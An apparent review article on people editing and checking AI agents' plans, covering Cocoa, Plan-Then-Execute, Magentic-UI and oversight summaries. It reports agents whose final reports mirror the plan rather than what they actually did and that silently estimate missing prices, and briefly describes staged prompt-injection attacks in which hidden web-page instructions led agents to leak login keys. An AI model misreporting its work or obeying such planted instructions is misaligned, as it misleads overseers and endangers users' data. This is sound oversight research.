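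Stability also saves users work, because they don't have to reread steps that haven't changed. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) traces the idea to earlier research on automated planning, which valued stable plans because observers and cooperating agents rely on knowing what comes next. The paper derives a threshold for the harm from disruption, above which it is better to keep a repaired plan than to adopt a new one, even if the repaired plan is strictly worse. Disruption does little harm to a council member with four boxes to read. It would do much more to someone who had spent an hour checking 40 steps, or whose colleagues had already begun work on some of them.

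Newer models face the same trade-off. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, tested ways of revising travel itineraries after cancellations and closures, using Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Flash. In one method, the model extracted the traveler's requirements and a conventional solver built an itinerary from scratch. In another, the model edited the existing itinerary item by item. On 200 trips with several simultaneous disruptions, rebuilding succeeded in 84 to 93 percent of cases, depending on the model, and editing in 67 to 76 percent. But successful rebuilt itineraries kept only about 57 percent of the original arrangements, against 86 percent for the edited ones. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the methods also differed in many other ways, so the amount of change may not explain the whole gap.

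A third method in that study first tried to replace the arrangement that had failed, and widened the repair to a larger part of the trip only if that didn't work. It did well on both counts, succeeding in 89 percent of cases and keeping 87 percent of the arrangements. It used no language model, and needed a trip already broken down into a hierarchy of tasks. Still, it shows that a planner doesn't have to either rewrite everything or keep its changes within a fixed part of the plan. A plan editor could likewise try to make the repair within the user's selection first, and ask permission to extend the selection if that fails.

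Local repair is easier when the software has already identified the failed step. *GraSP* (2026), which arranges an agent's skills in a graph and repairs the graph during a run, scored 79.7 and 84.1 on two benchmarks with local repairs designed for particular kinds of failure. Replanning everything scored 77.4 and 81.8, slightly worse than making no repair. In Ning, Li and colleagues' *ControlScope* (2026), the amount of the program an agent was allowed to change made little difference. An agent running on a DeepSeek model completed 414 of 585 app-based tasks when it had to continue the program it had written, and 416 when it could replace the unfinished part. Neither paper tested changes requested by a person, which AMBIPOM's planner has to make.

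### Faults that planners make by themselves

Each deliberately damaged plan has a single fault in a known place. To see what happens with real mistakes, He and colleagues had three models write a plan for each of the 200 benchmark questions.

| Planner | Faulty plans | Unreadable plans | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51 | 16 | 33.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 0 | 14% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5 | 0 | 2.5% |

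The faulty plans usually had sensible steps in a sensible order. Most of the faults were in the connections, such as an arrow to the wrong place or an input whose name matched no output. Many plans had several interrelated faults of this kind.

The researchers then tried to repair the 51 faulty plans from GPT-3.5 Turbo, with GPT-5.4 playing the user. Of the 51 plans, 20 gave the right answer after whole-plan feedback and one did after targeted feedback. GPT-5.4 had to find the fault itself and, for targeted feedback, also select the right part of the plan, so the result combines its errors with the planner's. A person might select better, but no single selection covers faults that are spread across a plan, and in those cases the advantage of whole-plan feedback may be larger than the main benchmark suggests.

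Better planners make this kind of repair less necessary. GPT-5-mini is far from the strongest model now available, yet it left a technical fault in only one plan in 40. Software can detect many of the remaining faults by comparing names and arrows. People who check plans from current models will probably spend little time reconnecting boxes, at least on tasks as short as these.

These counts leave out plans that run correctly but do something the user didn't want. The benchmark's questions have the same answers whoever asks them, so a plan is either sound or faulty. In the library example, a plan that counts Sunday visits to university libraries has no broken arrows or mismatched names, and GPT-5-mini could write it without adding to its five faults. A stronger planner might leave out university libraries even though the request doesn't specify that the council cares only about public ones,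 but the council member would still have to read the plan to check.

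## Three studies of people editing a single agent's plan

When a person edits a plan for several agents and the result improves, the cause could be the edit, a better choice of agent or a handoff that happened to go well. With a single agent there are fewer possible causes, so the effect of editing is easier to see. Researchers have also studied single-agent plans on a larger scale and over a longer time. One experiment has usable results from 248 participants, while the user studies of AgentCoord, FlowForge, AIPOM and AMBIPOM each had 13 or fewer. Another study followed people through a week of their own work.

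Some of these studies' findings don't carry over to teams of agents. The plans don't divide work among agents, so the studies can't show whether people notice when a step is assigned to the wrong agent. The plans are also lists, and nobody had to check whether one agent's output reached the agent that needed it.

### Cocoa: a plan inside a document

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) presents a document editor for scientific researchers, with a built-in agent that can search and summarize millions of papers. A researcher highlights a question in their project notes, and the agent proposes several plans for answering it. The chosen plan appears in the document as a bulleted list, which the researcher can edit like any other text.

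Each step also has a switch that assigns it to the agent or to the researcher. In the paper's example, a researcher, Nora, wants to know how AI agents could ask people for feedback. The agent lists relevant topics, and Cocoa then pauses because Nora has assigned the next step to herself. She picks a few papers she knows are good, and the agent uses them in the following steps.

Planning and running overlap in Cocoa. Nora can run the whole plan or one step at a time, remove irrelevant papers from a step's output, and then change later steps. If an edit makes the later steps pointless, Cocoa replaces them. Some participants wanted to keep the old steps for reference, so Feng and colleagues suggest branching, which AgentCoord already offered.

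### Where the time went

For the lab study, 14 PhD students and two postdoctoral researchers, all in or near computer science, brought open questions from their own projects. Each worked on one question with Cocoa and another with a chat window beside the same editor. Both setups used the same GPT-4o agent with the same tools for searching papers.

| | Cocoa | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to steer (median, out of 5) | 4 | 3 |
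| Easy to use (median, out of 5) | 4 | 4.5 |
| Useful (median of three questions combined) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Time spent reading outputs | 33.6% | 54.1% |
| Time spent changing outputs | 15.2% | 3.1% |
| Time spent planning or asking for new work | 21.5% | 17.4% |

No participant rated Cocoa as harder to steer than the chat. The difference in steering ratings was statistically significant, but the differences in ease of use and usefulness were not. Feng and colleagues conclude that Cocoa improves steering without sacrificing ease of use, but a small loss in ease of use could easily go undetected in a study of 16 people.

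The researchers interpret the time figures as a shift from passive reading to active involvement. Some participants did check and trim the agent's list of papers before letting it continue. But less time spent reading could also mean less checking. The categories also don't match exactly between Cocoa and the chat, because time spent "changing outputs" in Cocoa includes steps that people did themselves, which the chat didn't have.

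Participants completed 86 steps with Cocoa. They edited 28 and reassigned 15, so they accepted most of the agent's proposals as written. Nobody graded the results, so we don't know whether participants were right to accept those steps.

### A week of real work

In the lab, most participants gave every step to the agent, even steps Cocoa had assigned to the participants by default. Some were curious about what the agent could do, and one said there wasn't enough time to do steps personally.

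Seven of the 16 then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects, and they kept more of the work for themselves, including making strategic decisions, developing arguments, running experiments and reading important papers closely. One often kept the last step because it contained the project's main new idea, and said of such work, "I don't trust the agent." Short lab sessions may therefore underestimate how much control people want when the work matters to them. The evidence for this is thin, because the seven had volunteered to use Cocoa again, and Feng and colleagues give examples of the steps they kept without counting them.

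The comparison with chat also can't show which feature made Cocoa easier to steer. It could have been the visible plan, the editing, the pauses between steps or the ability to correct outputs. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing versions of Cocoa with some features removed.

In *SHRIMP*, Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a test of that kind with a pair of robot arms. Thirty-five people planned kitchen tasks, such as clearing a table, with three versions of the software. One hid the plan, another showed it and the third also let people edit it. People felt more in control with the editable version than with the hidden plan, and found the robot's behavior more transparent. Editing may not account for all of that gain, because the editable version also showed the plan and let people open each step and play it back one action at a time.

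### Data analysis by phase and by step

Two years before SHRIMP, *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues, 2024) studied plans for data analysis, a kind of work that people can mark right or wrong. A language model writes and runs code to answer a question about a dataset. The researchers first watched 15 people analyze data with a model through chat. The model often made assumptions about the data without stating them, so people had to work them out from the code. The researchers then built two designs in which the model writes down its assumptions and the user can edit them before it writes the code.

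The Phasewise design covers the whole task in three phases. The model lists its assumptions about each relevant column of the data and about the desired output, then writes a plan, then writes the code. The Stepwise design divides the task into small goals. For each goal, the model lists its assumptions and intended actions, then writes and runs a short piece of code before the next goal appears.

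One task asked for the 20 most popular Korean dramas that had only one genre. The model tended to count "Unknown" as a genre and overlook a few extremely high vote counts that distorted the ranking. One participant spotted "Unknown" in Phasewise's summary of each column's values and corrected the assumption before the model had written any code. A plan that read "filter for dramas with one genre" would have looked fine to someone who hadn't seen the data.

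### More control, but no more correct answers

Eighteen experienced Python users each did two tasks with Phasewise, two with Stepwise and two with a chat version. Kazemitabaar and colleagues had altered the tasks and data so that the model got every task wrong in all ten trial runs on each system. Participants knew they were supposed to find the mistakes.

Participants felt significantly more in control with the two new designs, Phasewise and Stepwise, than with chat, and found it easier to check the work and to step in and fix mistakes. But the new designs didn't produce significantly more correct answers or save time. Participants finished 101 of the 108 tasks, leaving one unfinished with chat, two with Phasewise and four with Stepwise.

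These completion rates are high partly because the experimenter gave hints. Whenever a participant said a wrong result was correct, the experimenter pointed out the problem. This happened in 31 of the 108 tasks: 13 with chat, 10 with Phasewise and 8 with Stepwise. The new designs may have helped a little, but differences this small could easily be due to chance. One participant said that Stepwise's extra checkpoints helped the results "to be correct all the time," but participants were at first satisfied with a wrong answer in 8 of the 36 Stepwise tasks.

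People may have felt in control because they could edit the code and ask questions about the data in a side panel, rather than because they could edit assumptions and plans. Both new designs had these two features, and the chat version had neither. Many participants were frustrated that they couldn't simply correct a line of code in the chat version.

Each design also had drawbacks. Phasewise showed everything at once, and participants felt significantly more overwhelmed by it than by chat. Stepwise was easier to take in, but some people disliked not knowing what was coming next. Several would have preferred to see a result before deciding what to change. One expected errors in the code even when the plan looked reasonable, so approving the plan first seemed like a delay.

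### Plan-Then-Execute: editing, supervising or both

Every task in that experiment began with a model that would fail, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when people edit a plan that is already right. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave people both correct and flawed plans. They recruited 347 crowd workers and analyzed data from 248, excluding people who failed attention checks and four who produced unusually many poor plans. An agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation.

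Participants were in four groups. One could edit the plan, one could supervise the run, one could do both, and one could do neither. Editing meant adding, deleting, rewording or splitting steps. Supervising meant approving each action, asking for a different one or specifying it by hand. Nobody could return to the plan once the run had begun.

The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5. The table shows the scores before and after editing and the percentage of correct results in each group. Where the two editing groups' scores differed, it gives a range.

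| Task | Plan score before editing | After editing | No involvement | Edit plan | Supervise run | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 13 |
| Pay a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78 | 66 | 72 | 75 |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44 | 36 | 42 | 52 |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95 | 75 | 89 | 82 |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98 | 92 | 91 | 90 |
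| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6 | 3 | 23 | 22 |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54 | 47 | 53 | 56 |

Overall, the groups did about equally well. Editing the plan significantly improved results on the currency task but significantly worsened them on the alarm task. It also lowered the average plan score. Supervising the run helped on the trip to Japan, where the plan was correct but the agent usually selected the wrong itinerary. Some supervisors noticed and corrected the choice, which they could not have done from the plan alone.

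People who could edit the plan found the work more mentally demanding, more rushed and more frustrating. They were also less confident in the plan.

The experiment can't show whether people are more careful when more is at stake. A small pilot group had rated the currency, credit card and repair tasks as the riskiest, and those were also the three with flawed plans. Any difference between risky and safe tasks could therefore be due to the quality of the plans.

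### How an edit spoils a good plan

A plan that starts with the top score of 5 cannot improve, so a few careless edits were bound to lower the average. The damaged plans also led to worse results in the alarm task. The agent set the alarms correctly for 95 percent of people when no one was involved, and for 75 percent when people could edit the plan but not supervise the run.

The request was for an alarm at 7:30 every weekday morning, with Thursday's then canceled and replaced by one at 8:00 in the evening. The plan had three main steps:

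1. Set the weekday alarm.
2. Cancel Thursday's alarm.
3. Set the new alarm for Thursday evening.

The software turned each main step into exactly one action and took the details from the smaller steps under it. A user might combine the second and third steps because both concern Thursday, and the agent would then carry out only one of them. Another user might delete "Get the alarm setting information" because it looks like a formality, although that line contained the time and the days. He, Demartini and Gadiraju don't report which edits caused the harm. But participants used the delete button 394 times across all the tasks, more than they used the add and split buttons combined.

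The same one-action rule caused the fault in the currency plan. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars, but the plan put both under one main step, so the agent bought the euros and stopped. Users had to split the step in two to fix it. Although the tutorial had covered the rule, only about one in nine of the people who could edit the plan got a correct result.

In both cases, people had to know what they wanted done and how the software would interpret the plan. He, Demartini and Gadiraju suggest showing the agent's intended action beside each step while people edit. A user who combined the two Thursday steps would then see one of the actions disappear.

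### Trust that does not follow the quality of the plan

Before each run, participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. In the two groups that couldn't edit, they trusted both the correct plans and the flawed ones about 87 percent of the time.

Being able to edit a plan didn't help people judge whether to trust it. The researchers counted a judgment as correct if someone trusted a plan with the top score or distrusted a plan with any lower score. People in all four groups were right about half the time, the same as if they had trusted every plan. Across all participants, the correlation between trust and plan quality was 0.056, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

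He, Demartini and Gadiraju suggest that people trusted the flawed plans because they looked plausible. All six were neatly numbered and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant wrote that the plans "look nice" and couldn't find anything to improve. But GPT-3.5-turbo formatted plans just as neatly when they were wrong, so a neat layout wasn't evidence that a plan was correct. The explanation is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it, because no participant saw a messier version of the same plan.

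The measure of trust is also harsher than it seems. People were asked about the outcome, but the researchers marked their answers against the plan's score. The credit card plan scored only 3, so trusting it counted as wrong, even though it led to a correct result 78 percent of the time with no human involvement. Trusting the plan for Japan counted as right because it scored 5, but it led to a correct result only 6 percent of the time. Even with a better measure, people would have looked too trusting. The currency plan never worked unless someone edited it, and at least 80 percent of those who couldn't edit it trusted it.

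Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how supporting text affects people's trust in a model's answers. They asked high school graduates to judge answers to science and math problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 61 percent of the correct ones and 53 percent of the wrong ones. With an argument for the answer, people accepted 75 percent of the correct ones and 58 percent of the wrong ones. With arguments for and against, they accepted 68 percent of the correct ones and 47 percent of the wrong ones.

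Palod and colleagues call the one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative." Their results are slightly better than that suggests, since the explanations increased acceptance of correct answers more than of wrong ones. But only the arguments on both sides reduced acceptance of wrong answers, and with 25 people in each group the differences are uncertain. A plan resembles a one-sided explanation because it describes how the task will succeed. A planner could also list how its plan might fail, though none of these studies tried that.

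In the study by He and colleagues, AMBIPOM's users checked less later in the session, so practice may not correct trust that starts too high.

### Why the findings differ

| Study | Plans at the start | How people felt when they could edit | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocoa | Written for each researcher's own question | Better able to steer | Not graded, and no more useful than chat |
| Phasewise and Stepwise | Always led to a wrong answer without help | More in control | No clear difference from chat |
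| Plan-Then-Execute | Half correct, half flawed | Less confident, more frustrated | Better on one task, worse on another |

The studies disagree largely because they measured different things. The favorable findings are about how people felt, and none of the three studies found that editing plans improved results overall. People who can change a plan do have more control over it, whether or not they use that control well. Plan-Then-Execute didn't measure how much control people felt they had, so its participants may also have felt more in control.

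The choice of tasks matters too. Editing can only do harm if there is something to spoil, and in the data analysis experiment there was nothing. How often plans are faulty therefore affects whether editing is worthwhile. Suppose a share *q* of plans are faulty, editing raises the chance of a correct result by *r* when the plan is faulty, and lowers it by *d* when the plan is sound. Editing then improves results on average only if

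*q* > *d* / (*r* + *d*)

In Plan-Then-Execute, the chance to edit raised success by about 11 percentage points on the currency task, where the plan was flawed, and lowered it by about 14 on the alarm task, where the plan was sound. At those rates, editing would be worthwhile only if more than half of all plans were faulty. If the loss were about 3.5 points, as on the flight task, the threshold would be roughly a quarter. These estimates are rough because each gain or loss comes from a single task, and editing brought no clear gain on the other two flawed plans. Newer planners also make far fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5-turbo. In the AMBIPOM benchmark, GPT-5-mini wrote one faulty plan in 40 attempts. Asking people to edit every plan from such a planner could easily do more harm than good, unless the plans often miss something that only the user knows.

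Cocoa's users were working on their own research and could decide for themselves which papers were relevant. The crowd workers were carrying out someone else's request, which had a fixed right answer, and they had nothing to add from their own knowledge. A review of 106 experiments, summarized by MIT Sloan, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination was more likely to succeed when people were better at the task than the AI, or when the task was to create something. Cocoa's users were better than the AI at least some of the time, when they chose papers or developed new ideas in their own field.

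General skill seems to explain less. Crowd workers who rated themselves as more experienced with language models didn't end up with better plans. The data analysts were experts in Python and still accepted wrong answers in more than a quarter of their tasks.

Timing may also explain some of the difference. In Cocoa and Stepwise, people could see the result of one step before deciding about the next, whereas in Plan-Then-Execute they had to finish editing before seeing the agent do anything. One crowd worker mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine," then realized that a couple needed another look. The worker wanted to test a plan, watch what happened, go back to the planning stage and test it again.

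## Magentic-UI: plan approval and the errors its users missed

Magentic-UI, an open-source prototype from Microsoft Research, lets people go back to the plan after a run has begun. Its team of agents starts work only after the user has accepted a plan, and needs the user's approval again if the plan has to change (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025). Some of the same researchers later found that users often missed the agents' mistakes, including when the plan was sound and the users had approved it themselves.

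### A plan to approve and a browser to share

An orchestrator writes the plan and directs three other agents. WebSurfer operates a web browser, Coder writes and runs programs, and FileSurfer finds and reads files. The orchestrator also treats the user as a team member and can assign them a step, though its instructions are to try the other agents first.

Each step in a Magentic-UI plan has a title, details and the name of one agent. For a request to list the latest papers on computer use, the plan has WebSurfer search for the papers and Coder put their titles, authors and links into a spreadsheet file. The user can edit the steps, describe changes in writing or request a new plan. The orchestrator writes an updated plan based on the user's edits, so the user has to check that the new plan reflects them before accepting it. AMBIPOM, by contrast, applies hand edits exactly as the user makes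 them.

Mozannar and colleagues expected that having users plan with the system would clear up ambiguous requests before a long run and let users add what they know. For example, an obvious plan for buying a laptop charger is to search Amazon, but the user may know that only the manufacturer's site officially sells it.

During the run, the user sees each action and a live view of the browser. They can pause the agents, type a correction or take over the browser, for example to choose a seat or enter payment details. Some actions also need approval. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval, and scrolling never does. The effect of a click varies, so a language model judges whether each one needs approval.

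These approvals help prevent serious harm. The researchers staged 24 attacks, such as fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions for the agents. None succeeded with the standard protections on, which include the approvals and running the agents in isolated containers. With the protections off, hidden instructions led the agents to send out private login keys. But the approvals don't catch a wrong price in a report, because reading a web page and doing a sum are harmless actions that don't require approval.

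The plan is a short list with little detail and no branches or parallel steps. On three of the four benchmarks tested, the median plan had two steps. An agent can take many actions within one step, and Mozannar and colleagues often found it doing more than the step described. Microsoft now says Magentic-UI can run on smaller models and consumer hardware, and it still includes shared planning and approvals.

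### Gains with simulated users

Mozannar and colleagues estimated how much a person's help improves accuracy by having a language model play the user on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that may require web browsing, code and reading files. The agents ran on GPT-4o and answered 30.3 percent of the questions correctly on their own. Accuracy rose to 42.6 percent when the simulated user ran on o4-mini, a stronger model, and to 51.9 percent when it ran on GPT-4o but had a human-written solution to each question.

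The researchers call these gains a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real person can step in at any time, while the simulated user mostly responded when the system asked. But the simulated user also supplied a final answer when the agents gave none. The better-informed version did this for 18 percent of the questions, or about 29 of them, and the whole gain over the agents working alone was about 35 questions. The written solutions given to this version often contained the answer. The researchers had instructed it to give only indirect guidance, which mostly worked while the agents were producing answers themselves, but when it answered for them, it may have taken the answer from the solutions. Much of the gain may therefore have come from those answers rather than from better plans.

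A person using Magentic-UI for real work doesn't have the solution on hand. They also get tired, and they may not read the plan.

### What 12 users thought of it

Mozannar and colleagues then watched 12 people use the system for an hour each. All had some familiarity with agents, but none had used Magentic-UI. They gave it 74.58 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire. Nine of the 12 found it easy to use, but only five wanted to use it often. Their main complaint was that it was slow.

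Seven participants edited the plan before running it, usually to add a personal preference. One called planning together their favorite part of the interface "from a safety perspective." Four participants said the agents followed the plans faithfully, but three were disappointed that the agents had ignored their changes. Six thought it unnecessary to approve putting an item in a shopping cart, though people did want to approve payments and emails.

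Another paper reports how the tasks turned out.

### Sixteen wrong results

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI's work. The first study seems to cover the same sessions, because the tasks match and both papers quote the same remarks. The 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, ran three tasks at once. They could edit the plans, take over the browser and try again.

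| Task | Correct | Acceptable | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a certain restaurant in the cart | 8 | – | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe website | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Work out the savings from annual aquarium passes | 2 | – | 10 |

Of the 31 finished attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result. The researchers marked generously. If a participant changed the request partway through, the researchers judged the result against the new request. They also accepted the agents' default choices unless the participant had specified otherwise.

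Participants noticed some of these errors but did not manage to fix them, so 16 is not the number of errors they missed. There was also no group that worked without a plan, and such a group might have done worse. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent, with 48 people working on live websites. The agent took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but those strategies did not help people correct such actions to the same extent once they were visible.

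### An error that no plan would reveal

The aquarium task asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. The family had two adults and children aged five and two, and planned four visits in a year. A reasonable plan would have two steps:

1. **WebSurfer:** find the prices of the annual passes and the daily tickets.
2. **Coder:** calculate the difference for four visits.

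Suppose the passes cost $300 in total, an adult ticket costs $40, a ticket for the older child costs $30, and the younger child gets in free. (These prices are invented.) Four visits would cost 4 × ($40 + $40 + $30) = $440, so the passes would save $140. Now suppose WebSurfer can't find the child's price and estimates it at $20. Coder then correctly calculates from that estimate that four visits cost $400 and the passes save $100. The agents followed both steps, but their answer is $40 too low.

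The agents' most common error in the study was estimating the youth price, which they did in six of the 12 attempts. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. Nobody could have found the error in the plan, because users approved the plan before WebSurfer looked for the price.

Other errors in the same task were easier to foresee for someone who knew the aquarium. It charges Washington State residents less, but the agents assumed that the family lived elsewhere. A user who knew about the discount could have added it to the plan. Only two participants noticed the assumption, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching. The agents then failed to get the resident prices for either of them.

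The agents didn't make this assumption consistently. When asked a similar question about the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, they assumed the family did live in Washington. At the aquarium, a visitor has to tick a box to see the resident price, and the agents left it unticked. The instruction "Find the ticket prices" would have suited both cases equally well, and a user who had seen it work for the museum might well have approved it for the aquarium.

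The one wrong pizza order shows that the log can be misleading too. A participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order, and the log listed three items as added. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser held only two items.

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) warns that users may become "liability sponges" when developers rely on them for safety without giving them the means to supervise. Someone who approved the aquarium plan could easily be blamed for a price they never saw.

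### Three ways to summarize a run

Participants in the first study had trouble with the long record of actions and screenshots, especially when they returned to a task after doing something else. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore designed three shorter summaries.

- The **flowchart** showed the agents' main actions as boxes, with arrows for their order. A larger box surrounded repeated actions, such as looking up the reviews for six hikes.
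- The **citation** summary explained the answer in a short text. Clicking an underlined phrase brought up the screenshot that supported it.
- The **specification** listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet, with a check mark beside each one the agents had met. Below these came the assumptions they had made, such as that a museum member would bring no guests.

Twelve employees took part, eight of them from the first study. They saw finished tasks and decided whether each answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to judge from the information given, and they could always open the full record. The researchers made all the summaries by hand from the agents' own account, so a requirement that the agents had wrongly recorded as met got a check mark.

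The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

With the flowchart, people accepted or otherwise misjudged most of the wrong answers. The comparison is rough because each summary had its own three questions, and the flowchart's may have been harder. The researchers also gave credit for "insufficient information" on some questions but not others. Still, participants' explanations suggest that the flowchart's design was part of the problem.

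### Why a sensible process is persuasive

Six of the 12 people said they accepted a wrong answer because the agents' approach to the task seemed sensible. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct." Another thought they would have followed a similar process.

The flowchart encourages this reasoning because it shows what the agents set out to do at each step but not how well they did it. A box for reading hikers' reviews looks the same whether the agent read them carefully or misunderstood half of them. However, the flowchart can reveal a missing step. One question asked for hikes recommended by at least three people with children, and a participant correctly rejected the answer because no step had checked whether the reviewers had children. The plan graphs in AIPOM and AMBIPOM have much the same strength and weakness.

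People seem to give too much weight to a sensible process when they judge an answer. It is some evidence, since a method that can't work will rarely produce a correct answer. But suppose a sound method has five steps, and an agent has a 90 percent chance of carrying out each one correctly. If the steps are independent and all matter, the answer will be right only 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, of the time, even if a user has read all five steps and found them reasonable. The plan for the trip to Japan in the Plan-Then-Execute experiment was a more extreme case, because it was correct but almost always led to a wrong result.

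The agents' reports can also make a run look more orderly than it was. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' plans, logged actions and final reports, using a collection of 5,851 real sessions. The agents never carried out about 28 percent of their planned steps, and the average report referred to about one action in 11. When the agents followed their plan, the reports matched the log well. The further the agents departed from the plan, the more their reports resembled the plan instead of the log. Someone who uses such a report to check whether the agents followed an approved plan may therefore be misled when they didn't.

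But departing from a plan isn't necessarily a fault. Developers were no more likely to change the agents' code afterward in sessions where the agents had strayed further from the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared only broad types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, so their figures can't show whether a particular report was false.

Many people don't look beyond the final result. In the first Magentic-UI study, four participants checked the work only if something in the output looked wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues heard the same from regular AI users they interviewed before their coding experiment. One said they didn't go through much of what an agent was doing "unless it is not working." Such users would have no reason to check an estimated ticket price of $20, because it doesn't look wrong.

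### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around the specification, the most successful of the three summaries. The interface marked each requirement with a green check mark if the agents had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red X if the evidence contradicted it. To help people who had felt lost when the specification was separate from the process, the researchers linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant passage and screenshot in the full record.

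Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of which were wrong. They used the new interface for four and a copy of Magentic-UI's ordinary record for the other four. They had about five minutes per answer and could search the web. The answers came from real runs with GPT-5, but the researchers again added the check marks and highlights by hand.

They report the differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual results vary:

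*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

Here *M*₁ is the average with the new interface, *M*₂ is the average with the old one, and *s* is the standard deviation of the two sets of results combined. *J* is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate the gap. For example, people who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one. The difference is −41 seconds, *s* is about 62 and *J* is about 0.97, so *g* is −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The researchers used a related formula for paired results to compare overall accuracy.

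| | Ordinary record | New interface | Hedges' *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time, when people found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Confidence, when people missed the error (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
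| Confidence, when people accepted a right answer (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

The reported figures imply that people found 13 of the 24 errors with the ordinary record and the same number with the new interface, though the new interface may have helped them find errors sooner. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from people accepting more of the right answers, two of which they had wrongly rejected with the ordinary record.

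The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary record, people were 1.4 points less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones. With the new interface, they were about equally sure of both. Doubt about a wrong answer is useful because it can prompt someone to check again or ask a colleague.

These results come from only 12 people, and most of the intervals include zero. The interval for confidence in missed errors only just excludes it. But Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) found a similar pattern with a different tool, HANSEL, which picks out the web pages an agent relied on, restores them with the agent's search filters in place, and highlights the evidence. Fourteen people each did four tasks with HANSEL and four with source links, and had the agent's step-by-step record available throughout. When they got the right answer, they took 130 seconds on average with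 HANSEL and 168 without it. Their confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. Accuracy rose from 75.0 to 82.1 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the agent's answer was wrong, people ended up with the right one in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it.

### Whether stating requirements and assumptions helps

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found some value in summaries. The specification led to the most correct judgments in the second study. People especially liked the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. In the aquarium task, a line reading "assumes the family does not live in Washington" would have shown users a choice that only two of them noticed. When people accepted wrong answers, they also cited a reasonable process less often in the third study than in the second.

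The specification may have worked partly because it was inconvenient. Participants took longer with it and consulted the full record eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation summary. Some complained that it was hard to relate to what the agents had done. If that is why they consulted the record, a specification that was easier to follow could have led them to consult it less. The researchers suggest studying this possibility, which their experiments can't confirm or rule out.

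Requirements and assumptions can also mislead users by looking reasonable. A participant in the third study found that the planning steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense, and concluded that the result was correct. The green check marks probably encouraged this. They repeated the agents' own claims, so they were wrong whenever those claims were wrong. A separate program that tested each requirement against the web page would provide better evidence, though it could also make mistakes.

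Several participants wanted to change the requirements and have the agents act on them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose letting people set requirements while planning and having an automated checker track them during the run, though nobody has tested this in Magentic-UI. For the aquarium task, the user could approve "use a published price for every ticket" along with the two steps, and the checker could alert the user if an agent estimated a price instead.

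### Standards that change during the work

Even a reliable checker would need a description of what the user wants, and users don't always know that in advance. In the first study, five participants added something to their request after seeing what was available, such as extra dishes from the restaurant's menu. Three changed the format of the result. One ran into technical problems on the restaurant's site and asked for a table comparing several vendors instead. Another noticed that the agents had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided five was "probably good enough."

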